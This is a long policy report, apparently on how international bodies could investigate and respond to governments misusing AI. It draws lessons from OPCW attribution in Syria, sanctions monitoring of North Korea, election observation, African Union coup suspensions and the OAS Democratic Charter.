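Chip sales, electricity use and satellite images of data centres give a rough idea of a country's computing power. They can show that a government has enough to train a large model, but not how it uses one. Experts at the London meeting wanted developers to disclose large AI workloads and computing providers to keep logs, though some warned that more efficient algorithms could make thresholds based on computing power obsolete. Running a finished model on police files takes much less computing power than training it, so a surveillance programme could easily look like ordinary office computing.

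An inspection would reveal more than any of these sources, but inspectors need permission to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but no member is known to have used this right since the treaty took effect in 1997. Even regular inspections can miss a lot. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons there in 2026, although Syria had promised in 2013 to reveal and hand over its stockpile. A frontier model would be much easier to hide than chemical weapons because it fits on a few hard drives.

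### Naming the perpetrators in Syria

Investigators can still build a strong case without the suspect's help, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has done in Syria. At first, its investigators had authority to say only whether an attack had happened, not who was responsible, according to TRT World's *Syrian regime air force behind chemical attacks, OPCW team finds*. A joint body with the UN did name perpetrators, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted to create their own Investigation and Identification Team. Russia and Syria opposed it, but OPCW members can decide by a two-thirds majority and none has a veto.

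In the OPCW's fifth report on Syria (2026), investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter attacked the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, dropping at least one cylinder of chlorine near a hospital. The attack injured 35 people whom the investigators could name and affected dozens more. The OPCW had kept the remains of the cylinder since 2017. Laboratories analysed its corrosion, paint and brass valve, partly to test whether someone could have staged the scene. Investigators also reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements, data on 13 samples, satellite images and computer models.

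The team needs only "reasonable grounds" to believe that something happened, a lower standard of proof than criminal courts require. The team establishes the facts, the OPCW's member states decide whether a country broke the convention, and courts decide whether a person is guilty. This division would suit AI cases too. Investigators could report which agency ran a system and whom the police detained as a result, without negotiating a legal verdict with the accused government's allies.

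The team has no power to compel anyone to give evidence. Syria did not cooperate with any of the team's investigations until after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. A member of the team first entered the country in February 2025, according to a separate OPCW document (2026). Jeles (2026) reported for the state news agency, in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, that the new authorities have since handed over about 100,000 documents on the old chemical programme. The report on Kafr Zeita appeared more than nine years after the attack, when the responsible government no longer existed.

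Governments may respond before investigators have established who was responsible. On 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack killed at least 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites. The OPCW confirmed a chemical attack in March 2019 but did not blame the Syrian air force until January 2023, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The finding supported the original accusation, but the three governments could not have known it would when they ordered the bombing.

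The team's reports have had some effect. In April 2021, a year after the first report, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, an advocacy group, counts six attacks that the team attributed to Assad's forces. The team also blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015, which makes the team harder to dismiss as a tool of Assad's enemies. Investigators of AI misuse could copy its procedures, but they would often have less evidence, because the best evidence of an AI system's role may exist only on the government's own computers, whereas chlorine leaves residue at the site of an attack.

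### The North Korea panel and its replacement

A UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea and reported twice a year. Its mandate expired on 30 April 2024 because Russia had vetoed an extension, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The panel had been examining reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with arms, so the veto also ended its scrutiny of Russia.

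In October 2024 eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. It is a voluntary group made up of the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European states (38 North, *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring*, 2025). The team's first report dealt mainly with arms transfers between North Korea and Russia, and with Russia's training of North Korean troops. Its second, in October 2025, covered cyber operations and IT workers. The American government later said that North Korea had stolen another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months after that report, bringing the total for 2025 to more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026).

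The new team can publish without Russia's consent, but it has less standing than the UN panel, which included experts from Russia and China. Every member of the new team is an American ally or close partner. North Korea calls the team's work "illegal" and unconnected to the UN, according to Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). North Korea would probably reject any critical finding, but the charge of bias may persuade governments that have not taken sides.

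Much of the evidence against North Korea lies outside the country, in shipping records, cryptocurrency transactions and the accounts of companies that unknowingly hired its workers. Investigators of AI misuse could also look for evidence abroad, because most governments buy their chips, cloud services and models from foreign suppliers. A coalition of supplier countries could therefore investigate a small state without entering it. The coalition would learn much less about the United States, where many suppliers are based and the government could forbid them to cooperate.

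### Donno's study of election observers

Better evidence may also make governments more willing to act. In *Who Is Punished?*, Donno (2010) asks why regional organisations penalise some governments for breaking democratic norms and not others. In her account, member states may hold back because they have geopolitical reasons to spare the offender, or because they are unsure what happened or how serious it was. She argues that international monitors can help with both problems, because public evidence settles some of the doubts and puts pressure on reluctant members.

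To test this, Donno compiled a data set of how regional organisations responded to electoral misconduct in Latin America and the postcommunist countries. Because she looked at only one kind of violation, she could compare responses to broadly similar offences in different countries. She found that the organisations were less likely to act against countries of high geopolitical importance and more likely to act when election observers had been present. The observers' reports also influenced the type of penalty.

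The study does not prove that observers cause enforcement, because they were not assigned to elections at random. Governments usually have to invite them, and regional organisations, which send many observers themselves, may send them more often to countries whose elections they already care about. The finding that powerful or useful countries escape enforcement more often has a similar weakness, since such countries may differ in other ways. Both results still fit Donno's explanation, but they come from regions where most governments had at least promised to hold fair elections. A similar effect may be harder to achieve for AI, where governments have promised much less.

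Donno later extended the work to almost 700 elections in *Defending Democratic Norms*, with case studies from countries including Serbia, Kenya and Cambodia. She concludes that regional organisations defend democratic norms more consistently than even the United States does. Their success depends on a credible response and a viable domestic opposition, but a government using AI might already have crushed that opposition.

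### What an AI observer could do

Election observers gather information systematically, analyse it impartially and publish their conclusions. ACE Project's *International Election Observation* says that 49 organisations have now endorsed these principles. An observer of government AI use could work similarly, under a standing invitation from each participating state. It would keep a list of the AI systems that police, security services and armed forces use, check who can give those systems orders, examine samples of their logs and interview the people affected.

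Voting takes place on a known date and largely in public, whereas a surveillance system operates every day and in secret. An AI observer should therefore concentrate on places where the system's effects are visible. Under a UN protocol against torture, participating states already let international experts visit places of detention. An AI observer with similar access could ask detainees why the police came for them, then request the corresponding records. If hundreds of detainees had not been charged and the police could not explain how they had been selected, the observer would have grounds for a report without seeing the model. Observers would have little access to military systems, though they might still check that several people had to authorise their use.

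Observers can be biased. Dodsworth's *Double standards* found that Western election observers held different regions to different standards. Between 2002 and 2012, fear of setting off violence and a wish to protect relations with strategic partners made them less willing to allege fraud, although these motives did not explain the regional difference. Regional observers face more direct pressure. IGCC's *Not Free or Credible*, on elections in Chad and Benin, points out that senior officials in regional organisations can easily lose their jobs, and that member states may stop paying their dues after criticism. Observers of AI misuse would need funding that the governments under review could not withhold, and the right to publish without their approval.

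A government accused of misusing AI could also invite a friendlier group to investigate. Some election monitors have praised votes that more careful observers condemned. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) found that conflicting judgements increase uncertainty about both electoral misconduct and the observers' reliability. A second report on AI misuse could create enough doubt to delay a vote on the international response, even if it persuaded few people.

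## Suspension after coups in Africa

The 55-member African Union penalises coups under a democracy clause, a treaty provision that lets an organisation act against a member that breaches democratic rule. According to *From Non-Interference to Non-Indifference?* (Bourekba and Pérez Marginet, 2025), no other regional organisation has sanctioned its own members as actively. The Union often responds to a coup within days but has much more trouble deciding when a government has done enough to return.

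### From the coup to readmission

The procedure dates from a summit in Togo in July 2000, when the Union's predecessor was alarmed by a new run of coups. The Organization of African Unity's *Lome Declaration* (2000) defines four unconstitutional changes of government:

- a military coup against an elected government
- a takeover by mercenaries
- a takeover by rebels
- an incumbent's refusal to hand over power to the winner of a free election.

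The organisation's chairman and chief official must condemn the takeover at once, and a council of member states then meets. The new rulers lose their seat in the policy-making bodies and get up to six months to restore constitutional order. During that time, officials gather facts and talk to the rulers, while other African leaders apply "discreet moral pressure". If the rulers still refuse, members can deny them visas, restrict official contacts or limit trade, taking care that ordinary citizens do not suffer disproportionately. The country remains a member and still owes its dues.

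At the same summit, governments adopted the Constitutive Act of the African Union (2000), which made suspension a treaty rule. Under Article 30, governments that come to power unconstitutionally "shall not be allowed to participate in the activities of the Union". The article makes no exception for popular coups or useful allies. Article 23 lets the heads of state add political and economic sanctions, such as cutting transport links, against a member that ignores the Union's decisions.

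The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, adopted in 2007 and in force since 2012, made it a fifth violation to change the constitution in a way that infringes the principles of democratic change of government. Article 25(4) bars those who carried out a takeover from taking part in the elections that restore constitutional order and from holding responsible posts in the state's political institutions. Without this rule, a general could seize power, win an election he had organised and return to the Union as an elected president. The Charter binds only the states that have ratified it, about two-thirds of the Union's members.

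The Peace and Security Council, a body of 15 states elected by the full membership, decides on suspension. It seeks consensus but can act by a two-thirds majority, and no member has a veto. The suspended government then agrees on a transition plan, usually with a timetable for a new constitution and elections. The Council follows progress through envoys, visits and meetings, and readmits the country when it considers constitutional order restored. Neither the Lomé Declaration nor Article 30 specifies how free the final election must be.

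The African Union has mostly not imposed the further sanctions. The Lomé Declaration provided for a five-member committee to monitor compliance, but the Institute for Security Studies' *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?* describes the Peace and Security Council's sanctions committee as newly established and still in need of staff and resources. Ryan Cummings, a risk analyst quoted in DW's *Can African Union prevent military coups like in Madagascar?* (2025), believes suspension has become the Union's only mechanism.

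### The record since 2019

| Country | Trigger | Suspension | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Army removes Omar al-Bashir, April 2019 | June 2019 | September 2019 |
| Mali | Coup, August 2020 | August 2020 | October 2020 |
| Chad | Military council takes over after the president's death, April 2021 | None | – |
| Mali | Second coup, May 2021 | June 2021 | Still suspended |
| Tunisia | President freezes parliament, July 2021 | None | – |
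| Guinea | Coup, September 2021 | September 2021 | 22 January 2026 |
| Sudan | Coup, October 2021 | October 2021 | Still suspended |
| Burkina Faso | Coups, January and September 2022 | January 2022 | Still suspended |
| Niger | Coup, July 2023 | August 2023 | Still suspended |
| Gabon | Coup, August 2023 | August 2023 | April 2025 |
| Madagascar | Army unit joins protests and takes power, October 2025 | October 2025 | Still suspended |
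| Guinea-Bissau | Coup before election results, November 2025 | November 2025 | Still suspended |

Six states were under suspension at the Union's summit in February 2026. The number was the same as a year earlier because Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau had replaced Gabon and Guinea, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *AU Summit 2026*. Six states were still suspended at the time of a special summit in Angola at the end of August, according to ABC Color's *La UA busca en una cumbre vías más eficaces para prevenir* (2026).

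The Council readmitted Gabon and Guinea after their coup leaders won presidential elections, an outcome Article 25(4) was meant to prevent. General Brice Oligui Nguema overthrew Gabon's president in 2023 and won the presidency in April 2025 with 94 per cent of the vote. The Council found the transition "generally successful" and readmitted Gabon the same month, according to TRT World's *African Union lifts sanctions against Gabon*. In Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya overthrew the country's first freely elected president, banned protests and had opponents arrested or driven into exile. Vanguard's *African Union says lifting sanctions against Guinea* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court credited him with 86.7 per cent of the vote in the December 2025 election. A civil society group called the vote a "charade", according to Africanews. The Council congratulated him and welcomed Guinea back.

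Amani Africa's *Informal Consultation with Member States in Political Transition* (2026) criticises the Council's silence about the rule more than the two readmissions. The Council could have readmitted both countries as exceptions while confirming that Article 25(4) still applied, but it repeatedly failed to confirm this. By the February summit, any officer planning a coup had two recent examples of coup leaders who had become accepted presidents. At that summit, President João Lourenço of Angola, who was finishing his year as the Union's chairman, criticised the use of elections to whitewash coups.

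The Council has a reason for leniency, because a coup leader who cannot run may choose not to hold an election. Guinea-Bissau's transitional charter barred General Horta Inta-a from standing in the vote planned for December 2026. On 26 November, the first anniversary of his coup, he postponed the vote to November 2028, as ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports. In his decree he cited a lack of technical and financial means, so the ban may not have caused the delay. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have not held elections either, even though Burkina Faso's ruler is allowed to stand. Still, the Union might have had to choose in Guinea between a flawed election and no election.

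The African Union's response to Guinea-Bissau has been mild compared with its original demands. Two days after the coup, the Council told the army to let the electoral commission finish its work and to inaugurate the winner, and threatened to sanction individuals if the army interfered further (allAfrica's *AU Suspends Guinea-Bissau From All Activities After Military Coup d'État*). A year later, after the postponement, the head of the Union's Commission, its permanent secretariat, expressed "deep concern" and asked the junta to reconsider the date, according to allAfrica's *Report des élections*.

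### Egypt, Zimbabwe and Chad

Egypt's power did not protect it from suspension. It has one of Africa's largest armies and is among the African Union's main funders. The Union's Peace and Security Council suspended it on 5 July 2013, two days after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, then defence minister, removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Other responses were more cautious. The United States avoided calling the event a coup, a label that would have put its aid to Egypt at risk, and the EU and the Arab League said little. Egypt objected that it had never joined the Union's democracy charter, but it was bound by the Constitutive Act.

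Egypt's power may have helped it return to the African Union. El-Sisi won the presidency in 2014 with about 96 per cent of the vote, and the Union readmitted Egypt that June, citing a "unique set of circumstances". But Gabon and Guinea later returned on much the same terms, and neither is a major power. Egypt's influence may have won an exception that the Council then found hard to refuse to weaker states. One case is also thin evidence of how the Union treats powerful members. Nigeria and South Africa have had no coup since the Union began, so nobody knows whether it would suspend them.

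The form of the takeover explains Zimbabwe better. In November 2017 soldiers confined President Robert Mugabe to his house, while a general announced on television that this was not a military takeover. The ruling party dismissed Mugabe as its leader, parliament began to impeach him, and he resigned. Emmerson Mnangagwa, the vice-president he had recently sacked, took office. Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, then chairman of the Union, had said that the events looked like a coup, but the Union welcomed the resignation and did not suspend Zimbabwe. (Doumbouya overthrew Condé himself four years later.)

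A resignation alone would not have saved Zimbabwe from suspension. Mali's president also resigned on television in 2020, hours after soldiers arrested him, and the Union suspended Mali the next day. Support from domestic institutions does not always prevent suspension either. Madagascar's parliament voted to remove its president in 2025, and the constitutional court invited the colonel leading the mutiny to take over, but the Council suspended the country. Zimbabwe's generals were unusual in keeping the ruling party, the parliament and the constitution in place, and in letting a civilian politician take the presidency.

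After President Idriss Déby of Chad died of wounds from fighting rebels in April 2021, a group of generals suspended the constitution, dissolved parliament and made his son Mahamat head of state. The African Union's Peace and Security Council sent a fact-finding mission and chose not to suspend Chad. It asked for elections within 18 months and said that members of the military council should not stand. Mahamat Déby extended the transition, then ran for president in 2024 and won.

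Security interests most likely explain why the Council did not suspend Chad. Chad's army was fighting jihadists alongside its neighbours, and the rebels were still active. Chad also had an ally in the head of the Union's Commission, a former Chadian prime minister. However, the Council suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which were fighting jihadists too. The difference may be that Chad's old government stayed in power under Déby's son, so its partners could keep working with the same people and no deposed president was asking to be reinstated.

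None of the three explanations fits every case. The form of the takeover fits the most cases, security helps to explain Chad, and power has mattered mainly when strong members have used it on behalf of others. In 2019 the Union gave Sudan's generals 15 days to hand over power to civilians. Egypt, which then chaired the Union, proposed extending this to 60 days, with Saudi and Emirati support, and the Union agreed. It suspended Sudan only in June, after paramilitaries had killed more than 120 people in a crackdown on protesters. Egypt was less successful in February 2026, when a Council meeting chaired by its foreign minister reportedly declined to readmit Sudan, despite Egyptian and Algerian lobbying (Pan-African News Wire's *African Peace and Security Council Declines to Lift Sudan's AU Suspension* (2026), citing unnamed sources).

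Tunisia is the most worrying precedent for AI-enabled coups. In July 2021 President Kais Saied claimed emergency powers under the constitution and froze parliament. He later dissolved the council that oversees judges and replaced the constitution after a referendum in which fewer than 30 per cent of voters took part. The Union took no position, and Tunisia later sat on the Peace and Security Council. Bourekba and Pérez Marginet attribute the silence to the Union's respect for non-interference and its narrow idea of an unconstitutional change. A president who used AI to win landslides and prosecute opponents would resemble Saied more than a military coup leader. The rule about refusing to leave office would not apply to him, because he would not have lost an election.

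### Niger and the split with ECOWAS

Coup leaders have stayed in power even when the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) took much harsher measures than the Union. Under its rules, ECOWAS has zero tolerance for power taken unconstitutionally and may intervene when someone overthrows an elected government. In January 2022 it closed its members' borders with Mali and froze Malian state assets because the junta wanted to rule for up to five more years. It lifted the measures in July, after the junta promised to finish the transition by March 2024, but the junta then postponed the election.

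Niger faced even more pressure. On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and its commander, General Abdourahmane Tchiani, took power. Four days later ECOWAS closed land and air borders, halted trade and financial transactions with Niger, and froze the state's assets in the regional central bank. Nigeria cut off its electricity exports to Niger. ECOWAS gave the soldiers a week to reinstate Bazoum and said it might use force if they did not.

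The African Union had already given the junta a separate deadline of 15 days. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against them. Nigeria would have had to provide many of the troops for an intervention, and its senators urged President Bola Tinubu to find a political solution. On 10 August, after its deadline had passed, ECOWAS ordered its standby force to prepare, but the force never entered Niger.

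The Union's Council met on 14 August and published its decision eight days later. It suspended Niger but took note of the ECOWAS plan without endorsing it, and asked officials to study the implications of an intervention. The Institute for Security Studies considers this refusal to endorse the plan a turning point that eroded the continental consensus against coups. The Council had good reasons to hesitate. Bazoum was a hostage, the fighting could have spread to three countries, and an invasion would have pulled soldiers away from the war against jihadists.

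The economic measures hurt Niger without restoring Bazoum. The government missed debt payments, and lorries carrying food and medicine queued at the border with Benin. In September 2023 Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso formed a defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States. On 28 January 2024 they announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, which they accused of imposing inhumane sanctions, acting under foreign influence and failing to help them against armed groups. ECOWAS lifted most of the measures against Niger four weeks later on humanitarian grounds, although Bazoum was still in custody and the junta had set no election date. The three countries' withdrawal took effect on 29 January 2025, after the year's notice that the ECOWAS treaty requires.

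The sanctions probably hastened the break with ECOWAS, but they were not its only cause. The three juntas had already turned against France and towards Russia, and they shared an interest in leaving any organisation that demanded elections. Leaving ECOWAS freed them from its election timetables, but they remain suspended members of the African Union.

The military governments of Niger and Burkina Faso have since made their rule more permanent. In Niger, a charter of March 2025 gave Tchiani a five-year term that can be extended on security grounds. Amani Africa's *Update on the Political Transition in Burkina Faso and Niger* (2026) reports that Burkina Faso abolished political parties in early 2026 and adopted a charter that no longer uses the word "transition".

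### The Gambia in 2017

Force had worked better six years earlier in The Gambia. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled for 22 years, lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow. He conceded, but rejected the result a week later. West African presidents flew in to persuade him to leave, and the African Union announced that it would stop recognising him when his term ended on 19 January. Barrow took the oath that day at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and the UN Security Council backed the ECOWAS effort but stressed political means. Troops from Senegal and other ECOWAS countries crossed the border, then paused for a last round of talks. Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January.

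The threat worked partly because ECOWAS would clearly win. The Gambia is a narrow strip almost surrounded by Senegal, and its army chief said that his men would not fight. Barrow was free, had recently won an election and wanted the troops to come, which gave them a much better legal claim than an uninvited force would have had. Jammeh also had a place to go into exile. Niger is more than a hundred times larger and had a tougher army, allied juntas in two neighbouring countries and a captive president.

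The Institute for Security Studies also lists Niger in 2010, Mali in 2012 and Burkina Faso in 2015 as cases where combining military threats with dialogue worked. It concludes that the Union and regional blocs should jointly threaten force against juntas that refuse to comply. But these successes may show only that threats work when the target is weak or divided enough to believe them. No coalition could make the same threat against a nuclear power that misused frontier AI, and a failed bluff could weaken the coalition's influence.

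### Talking to suspended governments

Diplomats who favour continued contact argue that a suspended government will not follow a transition plan it had no part in discussing, and that isolation leaves it dependent on whoever will still talk to it. Koné and Zahar's *Engaging Sahelian Transitions* connects the Sahel's coups partly to resentment of outside frameworks that many consider unequal or imposed. The Lomé Declaration also requires contact with coup leaders from the start.

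Sudan in 2019 is the best evidence for combining suspension with mediation. The African Union suspended the country while its mediators worked with the generals and the opposition, and the two sides agreed to share power that August. The protesters deserve much of the credit because they kept up the pressure through the killings in June. The settlement lasted only until the army's next coup, in October 2021.

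In April 2023 the Council began informal consultations with suspended governments, which had complained that they could not attend the formal sessions about their own countries. The meetings are usually between ambassadors in Addis Ababa. The Institute for Security Studies counts 18 rounds by February 2026, but Amani Africa's *Informal consultation with countries in transition* (2025) counts four by December 2025. Diplomats told the institute that they could speak frankly in these meetings, and Council members said they learned more about how each transition was going.

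The consultations have not persuaded juntas to give up power. Mali and Burkina Faso postponed elections they had agreed with the Union, and some governments refused to admit its officials. The Sahel's rulers want to discuss security instead of elections, and say elections cannot last without security. The institute blames the juntas' unwillingness more than poor communication, because ambassadors do report the Council's requests to their capitals. The Council also often meets several governments together, which leaves little time for each country's problems. It cancelled a session in November 2025 after some of the governments failed to confirm that they would attend.

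The Union has nevertheless moved towards more contact with the juntas. In May 2026 Mali's foreign minister informally briefed the Council about attacks in April on the junta's leaders (APA News' *Mali seeks AU solidarity amid Sahel security crisis*). In July the head of the Commission visited Burkina Faso to express solidarity against terrorism. He called the democracy charter "an important continental framework", less than four months after the country's junta had stopped talking about a transition. Such visits may save lives if they improve cooperation against armed groups, but they also give juntas recognition without requiring them to set an election date.

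Sudan's army-led government, which has been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, wants the Union to restore its full membership before any election. In October 2026 its foreign minister said that it was up to the Union to correct its position and that the head of the Commission was expected to visit, according to allAfrica's *Foreign Minister* (2026). Readmission might make it easier for the Union to mediate with the army, but it would also reward the generals who carried out the 2021 coup and favour one side in a civil war.

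## Democracy clauses and elected governments in the Americas

A democracy clause is hardest to apply when the offender wins a fair election and then dismantles the limits on his own power. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru did this in 1992, when he closed Congress with the army's help, and Jorge Serrano tried to do the same in Guatemala in 1993. Between the two events, in December 1992, the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted a rule for suspending members, but it applied only if someone overthrew an elected government by force, and Fujimori and Serrano were themselves the elected leaders.

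### What the Democratic Charter allows

In September 2001 the OAS adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter, which also covers abuses by elected leaders. The Charter is not a treaty, but it defines democracy in some detail. Article 3 lists free and fair elections, human rights and the separation of powers among its essential elements. Articles 17 to 21 set out what members can do:

- **Article 17:** A government that thinks its own democratic process or legitimate hold on power is at risk may ask the OAS for help.
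- **Article 18:** The Secretary General or the Permanent Council, where each member has an ambassador, may send a mission to study a worrying situation, but only if the government concerned agrees.
- **Article 19:** A government may not take part in OAS bodies while an unconstitutional interruption of democracy persists. The same applies to an "unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime that seriously impairs the democratic order".
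- **Article 20:** After such an alteration, any member state or the Secretary General may call a Council meeting without the government's consent. The Council tries diplomacy, and calls a special session of the General Assembly if diplomacy fails or the matter is urgent.
- **Article 21:** If the Assembly finds an interruption of democracy and diplomacy has failed, it suspends the country by a vote of two-thirds of the member states. Readmission takes the same majority.

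A parliament that is losing its powers, or a court whose judges the president has dismissed, cannot start this procedure. The Charter does not define how much damage counts as serious. Article 21 mentions only an interruption, so a government accused of gradual erosion could argue that the Assembly has no power to suspend it. That argument would probably fail if enough members wanted to act, because in 2009 they called a military coup an "alteration" and still suspended the country under Article 21.

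### Honduras

On 28 June 2009, Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him out of the country. Zelaya had insisted on holding a non-binding referendum on changing the constitution, although the Supreme Court had ruled the vote illegal. According to the BBC's *OAS lifts Honduras suspension after Zelaya agreement*, critics believed he wanted to escape the one-term limit, which he denied.

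On 1 July 2009, the OAS allowed 72 hours for diplomacy to restore Zelaya (OAS, 2009). On 4 July, its General Assembly suspended Honduras by acclamation, using Article 21 for the first time (SFLCN, *OAS Suspends Honduras*). The resolution also encouraged members to review their own relations with Honduras (OAS, *Suspension of the Right of Honduras to Participate*, 2009). Central American governments told their regional development bank to freeze loans to the country.

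None of this put Zelaya back in office. Honduras elected a new president, Porfirio Lobo, that November, and the United States and many other governments restored ties with him. The OAS did not readmit Honduras until 1 June 2011, ten days after Lobo and Zelaya signed an agreement, brokered by Colombia and Venezuela, that let Zelaya return. The readmission resolution, which Flores Flake (2011) forwarded to the UN in *Identical letters dated 15 July 2011 from the Permanent Representative of Honduras*, welcomes this agreement. VOA's *Honduras Readmitted to OAS* (2011) gives the vote as 32 to 1. Ecuador objected that nobody had punished the people behind the coup. Reporters Without Borders and a community radio association complained that the deal met only one of the four conditions they considered necessary.

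Suspension gave the OAS some leverage, because Lobo wanted his country's seat back and Zelaya's return to Honduras was the condition. But the plotters still achieved their aim of removing Zelaya from power, since he never served the rest of his term. Honduras was also about as easy a case as the OAS could expect. The violation happened on one morning, the victim was a president who could ask other leaders for help, and no member defended the new rulers.

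### Venezuela and Nicaragua

Venezuela's democracy eroded over several years. In December 2015 the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly. The Supreme Court, which President Nicolás Maduro's government controlled, annulled the election of three opposition members, enough to break the two-thirds majority, and then struck down every law the Assembly passed. On 29 March 2017 the court took over the Assembly's functions. In July the government held an election for a new Constituent Assembly, made up entirely of its supporters, which acted as a rival parliament. A neighbour that protested in early 2016 could have seemed to be meddling in a dispute between a court and a legislature, and by the time the breach was obvious, the legislature had lost its powers.

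Maduro's government moved to leave the OAS before the organization could suspend Venezuela. In April 2017 OAS ambassadors called a meeting of foreign ministers about the crisis, and shortly afterwards Foreign Minister Delcy Rodríguez announced that Venezuela would withdraw. She accused the OAS and conservative governments of trying to topple Maduro, according to Associated Press' *Venezuela says its renouncing membership in OAS*. Withdrawal takes two years, so Venezuela was still a member in June 2018, when the General Assembly declared by 19 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, that an unconstitutional alteration had taken place. The Assembly urged members to apply Articles 20 and 21 but never voted on suspension, which would have required more than 19 votes.

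The opposition-held National Assembly rejected the withdrawal, and the OAS still counts Venezuela as a member (Q Costa Rica, 2026). In 2019 the Permanent Council accepted the National Assembly's envoy in place of Maduro's. This preserved the country's membership but gave the OAS no influence over the people who governed it, because Maduro considered his government to have left.

Preserving Venezuela's OAS membership became useful only after American forces seized Maduro in January 2026. His vice-president, Rodríguez, became acting president (Congressional Research Service, *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026)). Infobae's *La OEA expresó su disposición a acompañar un eventual proceso electoral* (2026) reports that the OAS has offered election observers, mediation and help with judicial reform, but needs a mandate from the Venezuelan parties. Secretary General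 Albert Ramdin says the withdrawal never took legal effect, so Venezuela need only accredit a delegation to return (2001online, *OEA insta a Venezuela a nombrar representación diplomática*). He was still urging it to accredit one in September (Diario Primicia, *OEA insta a Venezuela a nombrar un representante para retomar su participación* (2026)).

It is doubtful whether the Charter permits this. The Permanent Council did not recognise Maduro's claimed victory in the 2024 election. Laura Cristina Dib, in written testimony to a human rights commission of the US Congress, says the Supreme Court installed Rodríguez by declaring a "forced absence", a category not found in the constitution. On a strict reading of Article 19, Rodríguez's government should not take the seat Ramdin wants it to fill. But he has a practical reason to offer it, because the OAS can hardly help organise an election without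 dealing with the government in power.

Nicaragua's exit was more straightforward. President Daniel Ortega's government had spent more than a decade weakening the courts and the opposition, and the OAS responded mildly. It expressed concern about fraud in the 2008 municipal elections and took no action over fraud in the 2011 national election. It condemned the government only in 2018, after a violent crackdown on protesters. When the OAS declared the 2021 election illegitimate, Ortega gave notice of withdrawal, and Nicaragua left in November 2023.

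No rival authority in Nicaragua could dispute the withdrawal. In June 2026 the OAS demanded that the government release people it had detained arbitrarily. When reporters asked what good this would do, Ramdin answered that Nicaragua was still part of the hemisphere, according to the Associated Press article *Asamblea OEA concluye mostrando solidaridad con Venezuela*. But suspension threatens a government only while it wants to belong, and the OAS no longer has a seat or a vote to withhold from Ortega, as it had with Lobo.

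### Whose support the OAS needs

Palestini and Martinelli (2023), in *Enforcing peoples' right to democracy*, studied why the OAS enforces the Charter in some crises and ignores others. They compared coups, executive takeovers and electoral frauds in member states between 2001 and 2020. They also used process tracing, which reconstructs the steps that led to a decision, to see whether the governments of powerful members, the secretaries general or civil society organisations had caused the OAS to act or hold back.

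An energetic secretary general working with campaigners was neither necessary nor sufficient for the OAS to enforce the Charter. The OAS enforced it only when the United States, Mexico and Brazil all supported doing so. Each of the three has only one vote, so their power must come largely from the other governments they can bring along. Palestini and Martinelli conclude that the right to democracy in the Americas depends on the changeable preferences of three presidents.

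An earlier study, Palestini's (2020) *Regional organizations and the politics of sanctions against undemocratic behaviour*, seems to contradict them. It analysed 55 episodes from 1991 to 2018 that were brought before regional organisations in the Americas. Palestini scored each response from 0 for no action to 1 for suspension or other material penalties, with 0.7 for a condemnation, and looked for combinations of conditions that went with high scores. Organisations imposed sanctions in eight episodes (six elsewhere in the article) and issued condemnations in another 11. They punished when someone without United States support threatened the sitting government of a weak country.

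The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier study includes organisations to which the United States does not belong. In February 2004, during an armed revolt, an American military plane flew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, into exile. The Caribbean Community, of which the United States is not a member, suspended the interim government that the United States supported. The OAS, where the United States has a vote, at first recognised that government and condemned Aristide's removal only in June.

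Both findings rest on few cases of enforcement. The pattern in the earlier study comes from four responses to three crises, in Haiti, Honduras and Paraguay, and American policy on Honduras changed during that crisis. A single suspension over American objections would refute the claim that American support is necessary. A safer conclusion is that a group of small states could not easily use the Charter against the United States.

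### Executive bias

The ambassadors who vote in the OAS represent presidents, and a president may hesitate to punish conduct that others could one day accuse him of. Scholars call this executive bias. The ambassadors themselves have little independence. In March 2022, Nicaragua's ambassador told the Permanent Council that his own government was a dictatorship, and he lost his post almost at once.

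The bias also affects whose complaints the organisation hears. Palestini points out in *Regional democracy protection* that legislatures and courts lack the access that presidents and foreign ministers have. When a president and a parliament are in conflict, therefore, usually only the president's side is represented. Of the 55 episodes in the earlier study, only one ended with an organisation sanctioning a sitting government for undermining democracy.

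Uncertainty, as well as self-protection, may explain why regional organisations fail to act. Hellquist and Palestini (2021) note in *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy* that ambiguous crises require a more sophisticated judgement than coups do, and that regional organisations generally lack the means to make one that all their members will accept. An honest government might not know, for example, whether a president was packing a court or reforming it. But uncertainty can't explain why the OAS did nothing about electoral fraud in Nicaragua in 2011 after expressing concern about similar fraud in 2008.

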